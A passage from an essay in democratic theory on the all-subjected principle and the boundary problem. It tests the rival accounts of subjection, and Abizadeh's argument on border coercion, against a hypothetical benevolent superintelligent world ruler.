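# The all-subjected principle under a superintelligent ruler with no outside and no exit

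## The question of who counts, and the ruler imagined here

According to the all-subjected principle of democratic theory, people who are subject to a power are entitled to a say in how it is used. Philosophers have mostly applied the principle to questions about existing states, such as whether resident foreigners should vote and whether citizens should keep their votes after decades abroad. In one long-running dispute, Arash Abizadeh used the principle to argue that a state must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as to its own citizens. David Miller replied that such controls prevent people from doing something but do not coerce them.

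These arguments assume a world of many states, where a person subject to one could conceivably live under another. The principle is harder to apply without that assumption. The ruler imagined here is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human or state, that intends to follow humanity's collective choice. It can enforce its decisions on everyone everywhere, so nobody can escape it by moving.

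### The boundary problem

Stockholm once held a local referendum on congestion charges. Only city residents could vote, and many objected that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. Suppose the city had tried to settle the objection democratically, with a preliminary referendum on whether commuters could vote in the main one. Someone would first have to decide whether commuters could vote in the preliminary referendum. Holding another referendum to decide that would raise the same question again, and so on without end.

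The Stockholm case comes from Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018). The boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to a say in a collective decision. Frederick Whelan named the problem in 1983. Before the people whom a decision affects can vote on it, someone has to determine who they are. If that determination should be democratic too, then, in Whelan's words, "we encounter a regression from which no procedural escape is possible" (quoted in Arrhenius, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, 2004). Because democracy is a method by which a group decides things, Whelan inferred that it presupposes a group and cannot supply one.

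The choice of electorate can matter a great deal. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London represented voters in Great Britain. Arrhenius suggests that an old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote across the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either one a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats, and counting the ballots more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

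Arrhenius thinks Whelan claimed too much, because a prior vote need not determine whom a decision affects. He treats that as a question about people's interests and the consequences of different policies, which calls for a theory and some evidence. Similarly, utilitarians do not decide what well-being is by asking which answer would maximise well-being. This stops the regress in principle but leaves a practical problem, because people also disagree about the theory, and someone has to act on one version of it while they do.

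### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear power station on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen, with the whole city within 40 kilometres of the plant. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, the maintenance rules and the eventual decision to close the plant. Arrhenius notes that the Danes would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident, yet they had hardly any democratic influence over the plant beyond the chance to lobby the Swedes.

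The two leading answers to the boundary problem give different results for these Danes. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects is entitled to a say in it, whether or not they are subject to it, so the people of Copenhagen should have had one. The all-subjected principle, as usually read, gives them no such claim, because Swedish nuclear law did not bind them. Someone in Luleå, in the far north of Sweden, was bound by that law and had a vote for the parliament that made it, though an accident at Barsebäck would have threatened Luleå far less than Copenhagen.

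The American political theorist Robert Dahl, who did much to draw attention to the boundary problem, gave well-known formulations of both the all-affected and all-subjected principles. In 1970 he proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but its implications troubled him almost at once. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray retell his story of a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his own people should vote in United States elections because of how those elections affected his country. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl emphasized subjection instead. He described membership of the demos as the "unqualified right" of "every adult subject to a government and its laws" (quoted in Dietrich, *Who are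 the people?*, 2023), though he made an exception for transients, people merely passing through.

The later formulation has a clear appeal. Dietrich explains that if self-government means anything, the people who have to live by the laws should make them. Fung and Gray trace this idea to Locke and Rousseau, for whom a government claims authority to command its subjects by force, and political rights make that authority legitimate. Affecting someone's interests is a much looser relation, since a foreign central bank or a popular film can do it.

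Robert Goodin and Arrhenius, writing in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), state the all-subjected principle more exactly as the claim that all and only the people who *would be* subject to a law, if it passed, ought to have a vote on passing it. The principle is conditional because nobody is subject to a law before it exists, so enfranchising only those who already *are* subject to it would leave a new law with no voters. It is disputed whether being subject to a law means having a legal duty, being exposed to force, or something else. Arrhenius suspects that the all-subjected principle is a special version of the all-affected principle, in which being subject to the law is the only effect that counts.

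The principles can also differ over how much say each person gets. Arrhenius reads the all-affected principle as covering both who is included and how much influence they have, so that people with more at stake should have more influence. Others prefer to give an equal vote to everyone whose stake is above a threshold.

Both principles concern who should share in the decisions of a body that already exists. Dietrich objects that this leaves out half of the problem. A colonial power might refuse a colony its independence but give every colonised person a vote in the enlarged state. Everyone subject to the laws would then take part in making them, but the colonised would still have a justified complaint, because the colonial power should never have joined them to that political community. Likewise, people with perfectly equal votes over what a ruler of the whole world does might still object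 that it governs all of them as one unit.

### The imagined ruler

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several roles that a very capable AI might fill. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the most modest role, the oracle, as an AI that only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may work towards wide-ranging goals over very long periods. The ruler imagined here is a sovereign in this sense.

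The distinction between a genie and a sovereign matters for the boundary problem. A genie waits for each command, so people can first debate who should give it. A sovereign keeps acting while they debate, so if it is supposed to act on humanity's behalf, it needs a standing answer to whose choices count as humanity's.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify the kind of agency, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. A singleton need not be overbearing, and Bostrom describes a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such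 as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. He also allows that the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals, which is the possibility at issue here.

No AI system holds such a position today. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) treats superintelligent authority as a possible future case. Rost concedes that researchers' forecasts do not show that anyone will build a superintelligence, but argues that enough researchers take the possibility seriously that governance theorists should work out their standards before specific proposals become urgent.

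The authority that Rost examines is a good deal tamer than the one imagined here. It has a limited mandate, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs periodic reauthorisation. The present case drops those limits and rests on four assumptions:

- The ruler can enforce its decisions on everyone, everywhere on Earth.
- It has good intentions, in the specific sense that it means to follow humanity's collective choice.
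- There is no outside: no person or place lies beyond its power to enforce.
- There is no exit: nobody can end their own subjection by leaving.

The first and third assumptions are similar, but one can hold without the other. Bostrom points out that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. Such a government would enforce its rules worldwide but still have an outside.

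Assuming good intentions removes the most familiar worry about such a machine, that it would pursue some purpose of its own. Rost makes a similar assumption for a similar reason, which is that better intentions will not fix problems of government that remain even when the AI sincerely tries to carry out its mandate. The boundary problem is one of these problems.

Fung and Gray open with the example of solar geo-engineering, the release of sulphur into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, because it would produce winners and losers all over the world, with milder weather in some places and worse storms in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five billion people would each gain a little from a scheme and three billion would each lose twice as much. The ruler could start it tomorrow but wants only to do what humanity chooses. If every living person has one vote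 and votes in their own interest, the scheme passes by five to three. If votes are weighted in proportion to each person's stake, it fails by six to five. Adding proxy votes for people not yet born could reverse either result.

The ruler cannot find out which of these is humanity's choice by asking humanity, since it would have to decide how to count the replies. This is Whelan's regress applied to all of humanity. Superior intelligence helps with part of the problem. If Arrhenius is right that being affected is a matter of interests and consequences, a superintelligent system might estimate those better than any census office could. But estimating people's stakes does not settle whether stakes should affect how the replies are counted. If the ruler decided that itself, it would in effect have chosen the result on geo-engineering too, even if it then sincerely deferred to the vote.

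Arrhenius remarks in a footnote that Whelan's regress has an obvious end, "when everybody is included". Including everybody would be odd for a congestion charge in Stockholm, but for a ruler over everyone it is the natural first thought, and it may well be correct as a default. It still leaves open who belongs to "everybody" and how much each counts. Arrhenius lists children, future generations and animals among those whose place in the demos is in doubt, and the example above raises the weighting question. Miller, in the collection that Bowman edited, divides the boundary problem into three parts: the domain of a body (where and to whom its decisions apply), its constituency (who takes part) and its scope (which issues it may decide). The assumptions of the case fix the domain but leave the constituency and scope open.

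### No outside and no exit

The last two assumptions are different, though they are easy to confuse because a ruler of the whole world would satisfy both. If a country mines its own border and shoots people who try to cross it, its residents have no exit. But they still have an outside, which may do a great deal for them even though they can never go there.

Bostrom explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state by listing ways the existence of other societies may limit how bad a state gets or how long it stays bad. A state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology developed elsewhere may filter in, and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these mechanisms would operate in a bad singleton. Of the five, only emigration requires that people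 be able to leave; the others can benefit people who are trapped, because they require only that other societies exist.

If no place lies beyond a ruler's power, no one can leave it, but a state can abolish exit even when there are places outside its power. Suppose the ruler set aside an island and promised never to enforce anything there. Someone who moved to the island would live under none of the ruler's rules. This resembles an exit, though the island would still lie within the ruler's power, and the promise would last only as long as the ruler kept it. Whether the islander is still subject depends on what subjection means. If it means being within the ruler's power to enforce, the islander is as subject as anyone.

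Internal relocation, a move between places with different local rules, more clearly falls short of exit because the person who moves still has the same ruler. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger of the whole civilisation going wrong at once. That would restore some of what an outside provides, since people in one region could see how people in another live and perhaps join them.

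Losing the outside and losing exit also affect the demos differently. A state that bars exit still has foreigners, and its power station can still affect a foreign capital across the water. Without an outside, no foreign population can be in Copenhagen's position. Every living person affected by the ruler's decisions is also subject to its power, so the all-affected and all-subjected principles give the same living people a say over the ruler as a whole. The principles can still diverge over particular rules. If the ruler lets regions make their own laws, one region can build a reactor upwind of another and affect people who aren't subject to its laws.

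## What makes a person subject to a ruler

Applying the all-subjected principle requires a definition of what makes a person subject to a power. The rival definitions all count most people who live in their own country as subject to its state. The law binds them, the police can reach them, they live under an authority that their neighbours mostly accept, and the state's rules shape much of what they can do. Perhaps this is why Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in a working paper in Bowman's collection, found the question "surprisingly underdiscussed". The definitions give different results for people at the edges of a state's power, such as expatriates and foreigners abroad whom its statutes cover.

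### Being bound by a law

On the legal account, you are subject to a law if you would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. "Liable" means legally answerable, even if nobody is likely to prosecute. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain people who had entered the United States illegally as children. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that immigration law still applied to these people, so on the legal account they remained subject to it. A broader version of the account also covers laws that give people powers, such as the law on making a valid will.

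It is less obvious whom a particular law binds. Swedish law requires drivers to wear seat belts, and there are two ways to read the requirement:

- **Narrow scope:** for every person x, if x drives in Sweden, then x has a duty to wear a seat belt.
- **Wide scope:** every person x has a duty to wear a seat belt if x drives in Sweden.

The choice between the narrow and wide readings determines who gets to vote. On the narrow reading, a Swede who never drives has no duty under a Swedish driving law and so isn't subject to it. On the wide reading, everyone alive has a conditional duty under that law, even a farmer in Peru who has never seen Sweden and complies without doing anything.

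The narrow and wide readings of scope both produce strange electorates. On the narrow reading, polluters get a vote on a pollution law, but the people who drink the water do not. Britain once required resident aliens to register with the police, and only aliens should have voted on that requirement. On the wide reading, everyone in the world gets a vote on Sweden's seat belt law.

Goodin and Arrhenius see the best hope in a mixed reading, which is narrow about jurisdiction and wide about everything else: for every person x, if x is in Sweden, then x has a duty to wear a seat belt if x drives. This gives a vote to everyone in Sweden and nobody in Peru. But it gives people who drink polluted water a vote for the wrong reason, that they might become polluters one day. It also builds the state's borders into the definition of subjection, although supporters of the all-subjected principle were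 supposed to show that the principle itself leads to roughly the electorates we have.

The problem of jurisdiction disappears under the superintelligent ruler because everyone is within its jurisdiction. The wide and mixed readings therefore both make everyone subject to every law. Only on the narrow reading are some people not subject to some laws. For example, only deep-sea miners would be subject to a law on deep-sea mining.

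### Being exposed to enforcement

A legislature can address a law to the whole world even if it cannot enforce it abroad. Under the enforcement account, you are therefore subject to a law if breaking it would expose you to the coercive institutions that enforce it. Goodin and Arrhenius trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that people are a sovereign's subjects only to the extent that it can physically hurt them.

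Enforcement can reach people abroad, so this test may not keep the electorate as close to home as its supporters might hope. Suppose Sweden bans online betting sites on its territory, and someone in Australia runs one from a server in Stockholm. The Swedish authorities may be unable to fine or jail the Australian, but they can shut the site down. Goodin and Arrhenius count that as exposure to Sweden's coercive institutions. They think the same problem arises for Ludvig Beckman's 2014 suggestion that a subject must both have a legal duty and be exposed to its enforcement.

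### Living under an authority

*The Boundaries of Democracy* (Beckman, 2023) defines a subject as someone for whom others make a decision and whom they expect to comply with it. Beckman wants the definition to cover scout clubs and chess federations as well as states, including the International Chess Federation, which has rules but no police, because any association can be run democratically or undemocratically.

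Beckman combines ideas from two legal philosophers. H.L.A. Hart argued that the power to make rules comes from other rules, as when a constitution gives a parliament the power to legislate. Joseph Raz held that authority involves a claim to legitimacy. On Beckman's account, those who make decisions under a system of rules claim authority to create morally binding rules for other people's conduct, and people are subject to the system as far as that claim extends. He calls this subjection to *de facto* authority, which in legal philosophy generally means authority that is effective in practice, whether or not its claim to legitimacy is justified.

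For Beckman, democracy is a method for making rules that claim to bind people, and it requires including everyone whose conduct the rules are meant to regulate. He explicitly rejects the view that democracy is concerned with decisions because they affect, coerce or dominate people. His stated aim is to make the concept of subjection precise enough to be useful in democratic theory, and he doesn't try to show that every rival account is wrong.

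### Foreigners under American law

Goodin argued in 2016 that the all-subjected principle does not really give the vote to far fewer people than the all-affected principle, although many writers prefer it because it seems to. States now criminalise some activities, such as terrorism and drug trafficking, wherever in the world they occur, and sometimes take steps to enforce these laws. Goodin wrote that anyone relying on the all-subjected principle to keep the franchise conventional would be "sorely disappointed" (quoted by Miller in Bowman's collection).

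As Goodin and Arrhenius read the US federal criminal code, for example, it forbids anyone in the world to give "material support" to terrorists, and it expressly claims jurisdiction over foreigners outside US territory. A shopkeeper who has never left Indonesia is therefore legally answerable to the United States if she breaks this law. On the legal account she is subject to it, so she should have a vote on it, and so should everybody else. The same would be true of a similar law in any other country.

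Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts the conclusion and argues that foreigners in this position are governed without taking part in governing, which democracy is supposed to rule out. A state can avoid the problem by not making laws with worldwide reach. But that would not help under the version of the all-affected principle that Goodin defends, which enfranchises people based on the laws a state *could* make as well as those it does make. Andrić allows that laws with worldwide reach might still be justified overall, even though they make government less democratic.

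Miller also thinks that states should generally stop making these laws and cooperate against cross-border crime, except where self-defence requires otherwise. But he denies that the shopkeeper is subject to the United States in the sense that matters. He describes the standard case of subjection as having to conform to a "battery of laws" backed by the threat of coercion. For Miller, subjection differs from merely being affected because it shapes a person's life, opening and protecting some options while closing others, which can support or threaten their autonomy. It also carries a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against that risk. Philosophers often define domination as exposure to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does.

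Miller says that few non-Americans would have known about these liabilities before reading Goodin. That seems to me the weaker part of his reply, because a law can ruin someone who has never heard of it. His point about shaping a life is stronger. The shopkeeper grows up, trades, marries and retires under Indonesian rules, and the American statute changes almost nothing she might want to do. But the statute might close off much of the work of an aid worker in Oslo who sends money to a region controlled by a group that the US government classes as terrorist. Miller's reason for excluding the shopkeeper would apply much less clearly to the aid worker.

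### How much subjection is enough?

If subjection depends on how much laws shape a person's life, it comes in degrees. Goodin and Arrhenius argue that it also varies by degree in several other ways. Someone who spends six months of every year in South Africa is more subject to its laws than someone who visits for a week. A seventeen-year-old American boy is more subject to the draft registration law, which will automatically apply to him when he turns eighteen, than an Australian is to Swedish residence rules, which will apply only if he decides to move there. In practice, democracies usually give a person either a full vote or none.

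The obvious solution is to set a threshold. In an earlier article, Miller suggested that outsiders have a claim to inclusion when a demos subjects them to its laws, "or a significant portion of them". Goodin and Arrhenius object that nobody can count laws in a meaningful way, since one long act can impose the same duties as fifty short ones. A handful of laws may also carry the heaviest penalties or govern what a person most wants to do. If we say that those few laws make her significantly subject, we seem to be measuring how much the laws *affect* her, which the all-subjected principle was meant to avoid. Miller's later test has the same problem, because it is hard to tell whether rules shape someone's life without looking at their effects on it.

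A government can also make some of its most important decisions, such as going to war, leaving a treaty or closing a border, without legislating, at least at first. People presumably should have democratic control over these decisions for the same reasons they should control legislation. But being "subject" to a war means being liable to suffer from it, which is different from being bound by a law.

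Problems like these lead Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, to suggest that the all-subjected principle might best be treated as a subset of the all-affected principle, much as Arrhenius had already suspected. They look for the most credible account of being subject to the law, but conclude that even the best account has serious difficulties and that the all-affected principle has to supplement it in any case.

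The table below applies the four accounts to four people. The resident foreigner is an Australian who has lived in Sweden for ten years. The expatriate is a Swede who left for Australia twenty years ago and owns nothing in Sweden. The shopkeeper in Jakarta is the foreigner covered by the American statute. The last person lives under a version of the superintelligent ruler that publishes laws, claims the right to make them, and enforces them.

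| Person | Bound by law | Exposed to enforcement | Under an authority | Life shaped by enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident foreigner, under Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expatriate, under Sweden | Only by laws that follow citizens abroad | Very little, unless she returns | Only as far as Sweden claims to direct citizens abroad | Mostly no |
| Shopkeeper in Jakarta, under the United States | Yes, by this statute | Only if US officials, or others acting for them, can reach her or her property | Yes, if the US claims authority over her conduct | No |
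| Anyone under the superintelligent ruler | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its claim to authority is effective | Yes, if the laws cover much of life |

The resident foreigner has a strong claim to a vote on every account, though most states withhold one in national elections. Many states let the expatriate keep her vote, though her claim is weak. So even in ordinary cases, the accounts don't just describe existing practice. The accounts disagree most about the shopkeeper. The person under the superintelligent ruler seems the easiest case, but only because this version of the ruler governs through laws, as a state does.

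### A ruler without laws

Andrić advised states that they can avoid having foreign subjects by not making laws for foreigners. Suppose the ruler extends this advice to everyone and repeals all its laws, while keeping all its power. It now publishes nothing and gives no orders, but arranges for things to turn out as it has decided.

Suppose the ruler decides to end coal mining without banning it. Spare parts for the machinery stop arriving, lenders turn the mines down, and cheap electricity appears in towns that used to burn coal. A miner in Silesia loses his job and can't find another like it anywhere. No rule forbade his work, and he may never learn that anyone made a decision. The ruler uses much the same methods to settle where people can build, what they can buy and which careers exist.

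On the legal account, this ruler has no subjects, because it has no laws under which anyone could be liable to prosecution. This holds whether we read "laws" narrowly or widely. The combined test, which also requires a legal duty, gives the same result.

The enforcement account's answer depends on how it defines subjection. If subjection means exposure to institutions that would enforce a law against you, the ruler has no subjects, because there is again no law. If, as Bentham said, a sovereign's subjects are those it has the physical power to hurt, the ruler has more than eight billion subjects.

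On Beckman's account, a ruler that claims no authority over anyone's conduct and expects no one to comply has no subjects. In his own paper in Bowman's collection, he explains why he insists on rules, using the example of dinner guests who follow conflicting rules of etiquette. Nobody decided on those rules, so nobody could have been left out of the decision. If the guests agree on a procedure for choosing common rules, everyone the rules will bind has a claim to take part. Beckman concludes that democratic claims arise only where people are subject to rules that are made according to rules.

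This explains why nobody has a right to vote on table manners, but the miner's situation is different. Etiquette develops without anyone deciding on it, whereas the ruler decided to close the mines and only a rule addressed to the miner is missing. Beckman could reply that the miner has a serious complaint, but that it is about domination or injustice rather than exclusion from a demos. That position is consistent and suits his aim of clarifying what democracy is about. But it implies that a ruler owes people a say if it announces its decisions as laws, and not if it does the same things silently. Published laws at least tell people what the ruler has decided and let them plan around it, so it would be odd if a ruler could escape democratic claims by not publishing them.

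Miller's account can also be read two ways. If subjection requires a battery of enforced laws, the miner isn't subject to anything. But Miller offered the battery of laws as the standard case, and he said it matters because it opens some options and closes others throughout a person's life. The ruler does this to everyone, more thoroughly than any state does, so if shaping people's options in this way is enough for subjection, billions of people are subject to the ruler, including the miner.

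I think the reason is what matters, and one of Andrić's cases supports this. He imagines a country, Lazyland, that saves itself trouble by giving the traffic code of its neighbour, Bureaucracia, the force of law. Any new speed limit in Bureaucracia will then bind the Lazylanders too, so on the legal account they should have a vote there. But as Andrić says, the Bureaucracians don't presume to govern Lazyland. They are making rules for themselves, and the Lazylanders have chosen to copy them. One might object that only Lazyland's own law binds its people. If Andrić is right, though, people can be bound by a decision without being governed by those who make it. The miner is governed without being bound, so a legal duty seems neither sufficient nor necessary for the kind of subjection that ought to bring a say.

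It doesn't follow that Bentham's physical power is the right test. A state with enough nuclear missiles could hurt almost anyone on Earth, but it is implausible that everyone is therefore its subject and should vote in its elections. Miller's test avoids this result because unlaunched missiles do little to determine which jobs or homes are open to a person in another country.

Miller's test has trouble, however, with a ruler that keeps its full power but for now leaves everyone alone. Miller requires subjection that "actually shapes a person's life" and sets aside merely hypothetical threats, so this idle ruler would have no subjects. Yet he also wants people to have a vote because it protects them against domination, and on the usual definition an idle ruler dominates everyone, since it could interfere tomorrow. Someone who accepts Miller's test has to decide whether the main concern is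 actual interference or the standing possibility of it. Under a superintelligent ruler, the possibility seems more important, because by the time the ruler acts it may be too late to set up a way of giving people a say.

The case of the lawless ruler also gives some support to Goodin and Arrhenius. Without laws, we can identify the ruler's subjects only by looking at what it does, or could do, to people's lives, and that test is close to the all-affected principle. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, explains the appeal of that principle in the language of subjection: people without a say are likely to be "subject to forces" over which they have "little or no control". Still, the ruler's control differs from many other effects. A foreign central bank may raise the miner's mortgage payments, but it doesn't decide which jobs exist, where he can live and whether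 anyone may compete with it. One can accept that subjection is a kind of effect and still think that control over most of a person's options deserves separate treatment.

Under this ruler the two principles cover the same living people, but merging them could still change how much say each person should have. Goodin and Arrhenius observe that writers usually treat subjection as all or nothing. This fits naturally with one equal vote each, so the miner and a dentist in Lisbon would have the same say over the future of coal. If subjection is just one way of being affected, and influence should be proportional to what people have at stake, the miner should have more say than the dentist.

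## Abizadeh's argument that border coercion requires an unbounded demos

Philosophers often treat border control as a conflict between liberalism and democracy. Liberals care about the rights people have as human beings, which seems to favour open borders. Democrats want peoples to govern themselves, and a people that cannot decide whom to admit seems to have lost a basic part of self-government. Michael Walzer, who defended a state's right to close its borders, thought that decisions about admission were central to self-determination.

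In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argued that democrats had drawn the wrong conclusion from their own theory, because if a state must answer democratically to the people it coerces at home, it must also answer to the people it coerces at the border. He was addressing readers who already accepted democracy, so he didn't defend it.

### The premises

The argument has two stated premises:

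1. A state that exercises coercive political power must justify it democratically to everyone over whom it exercises that power.
2. A state's border controls exercise coercive power over foreigners as well as members.

It follows that the state owes foreigners a democratic justification for its border controls.

Democratic justification demands more than liberal justification. A liberal, as Abizadeh uses the term, asks whether one *could* justify an institution to everyone, given their interests and their standing as free and equal persons. A philosopher might answer that alone, and an enlightened autocrat could pass the test by issuing excellent laws. A democrat also wants the people under the laws to have a real opportunity to take part in making them, on terms consistent with their freedom and equality, so the autocrat fails however good the laws are. In *Democratic Legitimacy and State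 Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) accordingly restates his thesis as a claim that foreigners have a right to participate in the political processes that produce border controls.

Neither premise is about effects. An American cotton subsidy might ruin a farmer in Mali, but it doesn't threaten him with force, so this argument gives him no claim to a say in it. Although the all-affected principle would have led to his conclusion more easily, Abizadeh sets it aside, without rejecting it, because the conclusion is harder to resist if it follows from a narrower principle.

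The argument also needs a premise that the list leaves unstated, which is that "everyone" in the first premise means every person. A defender of state sovereignty would read it as every citizen. Abizadeh calls his own reading the unbounded demos thesis and defends it separately.

### Why coercion needs a justification

The first premise rests on Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy, the ideal of people who are partly the authors of their own lives. According to Raz, a person can live autonomously only if three conditions hold:

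- She has the mental capacities to form projects and pursue them.
- She has an adequate range of valuable options.
- She is independent, which means free from subjection to another's will through coercion or manipulation.

Autonomy requires the ability to plan, enough good options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion sometimes damages the first condition, as when a prisoner comes out of years of isolation unable to plan. It always removes some option, but it damages the second condition only when too few good options remain. It always damages the third. If a landslide closes the only road over a mountain pass, and soldiers close the same road a year later, travellers lose the same option both times, but only the soldiers subject them to somebody else's will. Abizadeh thinks a slave lacks autonomy for the same reason, even if her master leaves her plenty of good options.

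Following Michael Blake, he then adopts the autonomy principle, which requires a state either to give up a practice that coerces people or to justify it in a way that is consistent with their autonomy. Such a practice can be justified because autonomy itself may depend on coercive institutions. A law against kidnapping, for example, coerces everyone but may leave each person with more control over their life than they would have without it.

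The argument relies mainly on independence. Japan's border controls, for example, barely limit the options of a contented dentist in Lisbon, who has plenty of them in Portugal. If only her range of options mattered, Japan would owe her nothing. She has a claim only if the threat of force itself invades her autonomy, regardless of how it affects her options.

### Being subject to coercion and being coerced

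The second premise needs an explanation of how a country's border controls could coerce the many people who never think about moving there. Abizadeh replies that someone can be subject to coercion without actually being coerced. For example, a law against murder threatens every resident, including the great majority who would never kill anyone, but it actually coerces only those whom it helps to stop.

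States subject people to coercion through acts and through threats. A coercive act takes away in advance a possibility that someone would otherwise have had. Using physical force on a person's body, or restricting the space it can move in, is enough to make such an act coercive, and so is effectively authorising agents to use force later. A coercive threat works by communication. Abizadeh adapts his definition of it from Raz and Robert Nozick. A threat by P, such as a state, subjects a person Q to coercion only if:

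1. P communicates to Q that it intends to bring about an outcome X if Q does some action A.
2. Q believes that doing A and suffering X would be worse for her than doing neither, so that X gives her a reason not to do A.
3. P threatens X because it believes that X gives Q this reason.
4. Q believes that P can bring about X and intends to do so if she does A.

The threat actually coerces Q only if two further conditions hold:

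5. Q doesn't do A.
6. Part of her reason for not doing A is to avoid X.

To conditions 1 to 4, which are necessary, Abizadeh adds another necessary condition, N, that the threat must invade Q's autonomy. He then proposes condition S, that X involves physical force against Q, and holds that conditions 1 to 4 and S are together sufficient. From N and S he infers that any threat of physical force that meets conditions 1 to 4 invades autonomy.

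In the main text, Abizadeh describes S as sufficient when combined with conditions 1 to 4 *and* N, which would mean assuming that the threat invades autonomy in order to prove that it does. The formal version in his notes avoids this circularity by leaving N out of the starting conditions, but it assumes that threats of force are coercive in the relevant sense. His substantive reason is that anyone who makes such a threat interferes with a person's pursuit of her own ends by proposing to use her body for purposes that aren't hers.

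He applies the definition to four groups of people, Mexicans and Zambians alike, who stand in different relations to the US border.

| Person | Threat conditions met | Subject to coercion? | Actually coerced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agents physically stop her from crossing | None needed, since force is a coercive act | Yes | Yes, by force |
| She stays away for fear of legal sanctions | 1 to 6 | Yes | Yes, by the threat |
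| She crosses illegally | 1 to 4 | Yes | No |
| She never had any intention of coming | 1 to 5 | Yes | No |

The autonomy principle asks only whether someone is subject to coercion, so on this account the United States owes a justification to all four.

The last row seems too generous in one respect. Conditions 2 and 4 concern what Q believes, and a Zambian villager who knows nothing about American border law has no belief about what American border agents would do to her. Under the definition as it stands, the threat therefore doesn't subject her to coercion. Abizadeh can still include people like her, but only because the United States has authorised its agents to stop them by force, whether or not they know about it.

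### Why the demos cannot have a fixed edge

Abizadeh expects critics to attack the unstated premise that "everyone" means all persons. He defends it by arguing that the alternative view, that a demos is inherently bounded, is incoherent. On that view, a people can exist only if some persons do not belong to it. Chantal Mouffe, for instance, held that democratic equality requires distinguishing those who belong to the demos from those outside it.

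Abizadeh's first objection rests on Whelan's regress. Deciding who belongs to the people is itself an exercise of power, and because of the regress no vote can settle it. A theory that treats power as legitimate only when it matches the people's will must therefore accept at least one major exercise of power that fails the theory's own test.

The second charge, the externality problem, would remain even if someone stopped the regress. An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on third parties. Abizadeh argues that civic borders, the lines between members and non-members, impose something similar by their nature. Drawing one exercises power over people on both sides but denies a vote to those outside. A democratic state claims legitimacy because it answers to the people over whom it exercises power, yet it claims a right to ignore the views of those its border excludes. Generous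 admission rules would reduce the number of people in this position without removing the problem. The problem extends to the physical border when citizenship determines who may cross.

Abizadeh thinks both problems come from picturing the people as a group that exists before politics and whose will makes power legitimate. In *On the Demos and Its Kin*, Abizadeh (2012) argues that a theory that needs a pre-existing people will look for something to mark it out, such as a national culture, and that because culture cannot fix the boundary either, the theory ends up relying on ethnicity. He instead starts with power and asks whether those subject to it can justify it to one another. The demos then extends as far as mutual justification can go, which he takes to include all persons.

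Abizadeh's argument also undercuts the appeal to self-determination that he began by opposing. Citizens who claim a right to determine their own borders assume that they are the relevant "self", which is the point in dispute.

### What an unbounded demos would require

Abizadeh separates the existence of a border from control over it, so his thesis does not call for a world government that abolishes borders. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have a border that people cross freely, and the two provinces settle its rules jointly through federal institutions.

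Abizadeh considers five reasons for having borders: they preserve a variety of ways of life, guard against tyranny, let people choose their fellow citizens, keep government close to the governed, and protect minorities. He finds that only protecting minorities is compatible with letting members alone decide to close a border, and then only in special circumstances.

His discussion of the third reason uses five groups of equal size in a world with two states. A and B want to live together without the others, and D and E want the same for themselves. C wants to join D and E. If C joins them, A, B and C get what they want, and D and E don't. If insiders may exclude whomever they like, D and E can refuse C, who must then live with A and B. Only D and E then get what they want. The example shows that a principle based on people's preferences about whom to live with cannot count only the preferences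 of those already inside. It doesn't show that C should always win, since D and E might have weightier reasons.

Abizadeh offers the unbounded demos as a standard for criticising actual institutions, and compares it to the standard by which campaigners judged democracies that denied women the vote. He says that no global demos exists in the sense of an organised people aware of itself. States could move closer to the standard by setting up global institutions, negotiating entry rules in joint democratic bodies, or letting some foreigners take part in domestic decisions about the border. A state could still control its own border if institutions that answered to everyone had delegated that power to it.

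Abizadeh also rejects a simple majority vote of the world's population. Border coercion invades the independence of everyone subject to it, so everyone should have some say, but it damages the other two conditions of autonomy only for some. He therefore suggests several grades of participation. Foreigners for whom entry has little value would have the weakest rights, those for whom it is a valuable option would have stronger rights, and those who need it for an adequate range of options would have stronger rights still. Citizens would perhaps have the strongest.

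One reader objected that this indirectly reintroduced the all-affected principle. Abizadeh replied that interests matter only for ranking people who are already subject to coercion. Under this argument, the cotton farmer in Mali still has no claim to be included, however much he stands to lose.

### Objections to the second premise

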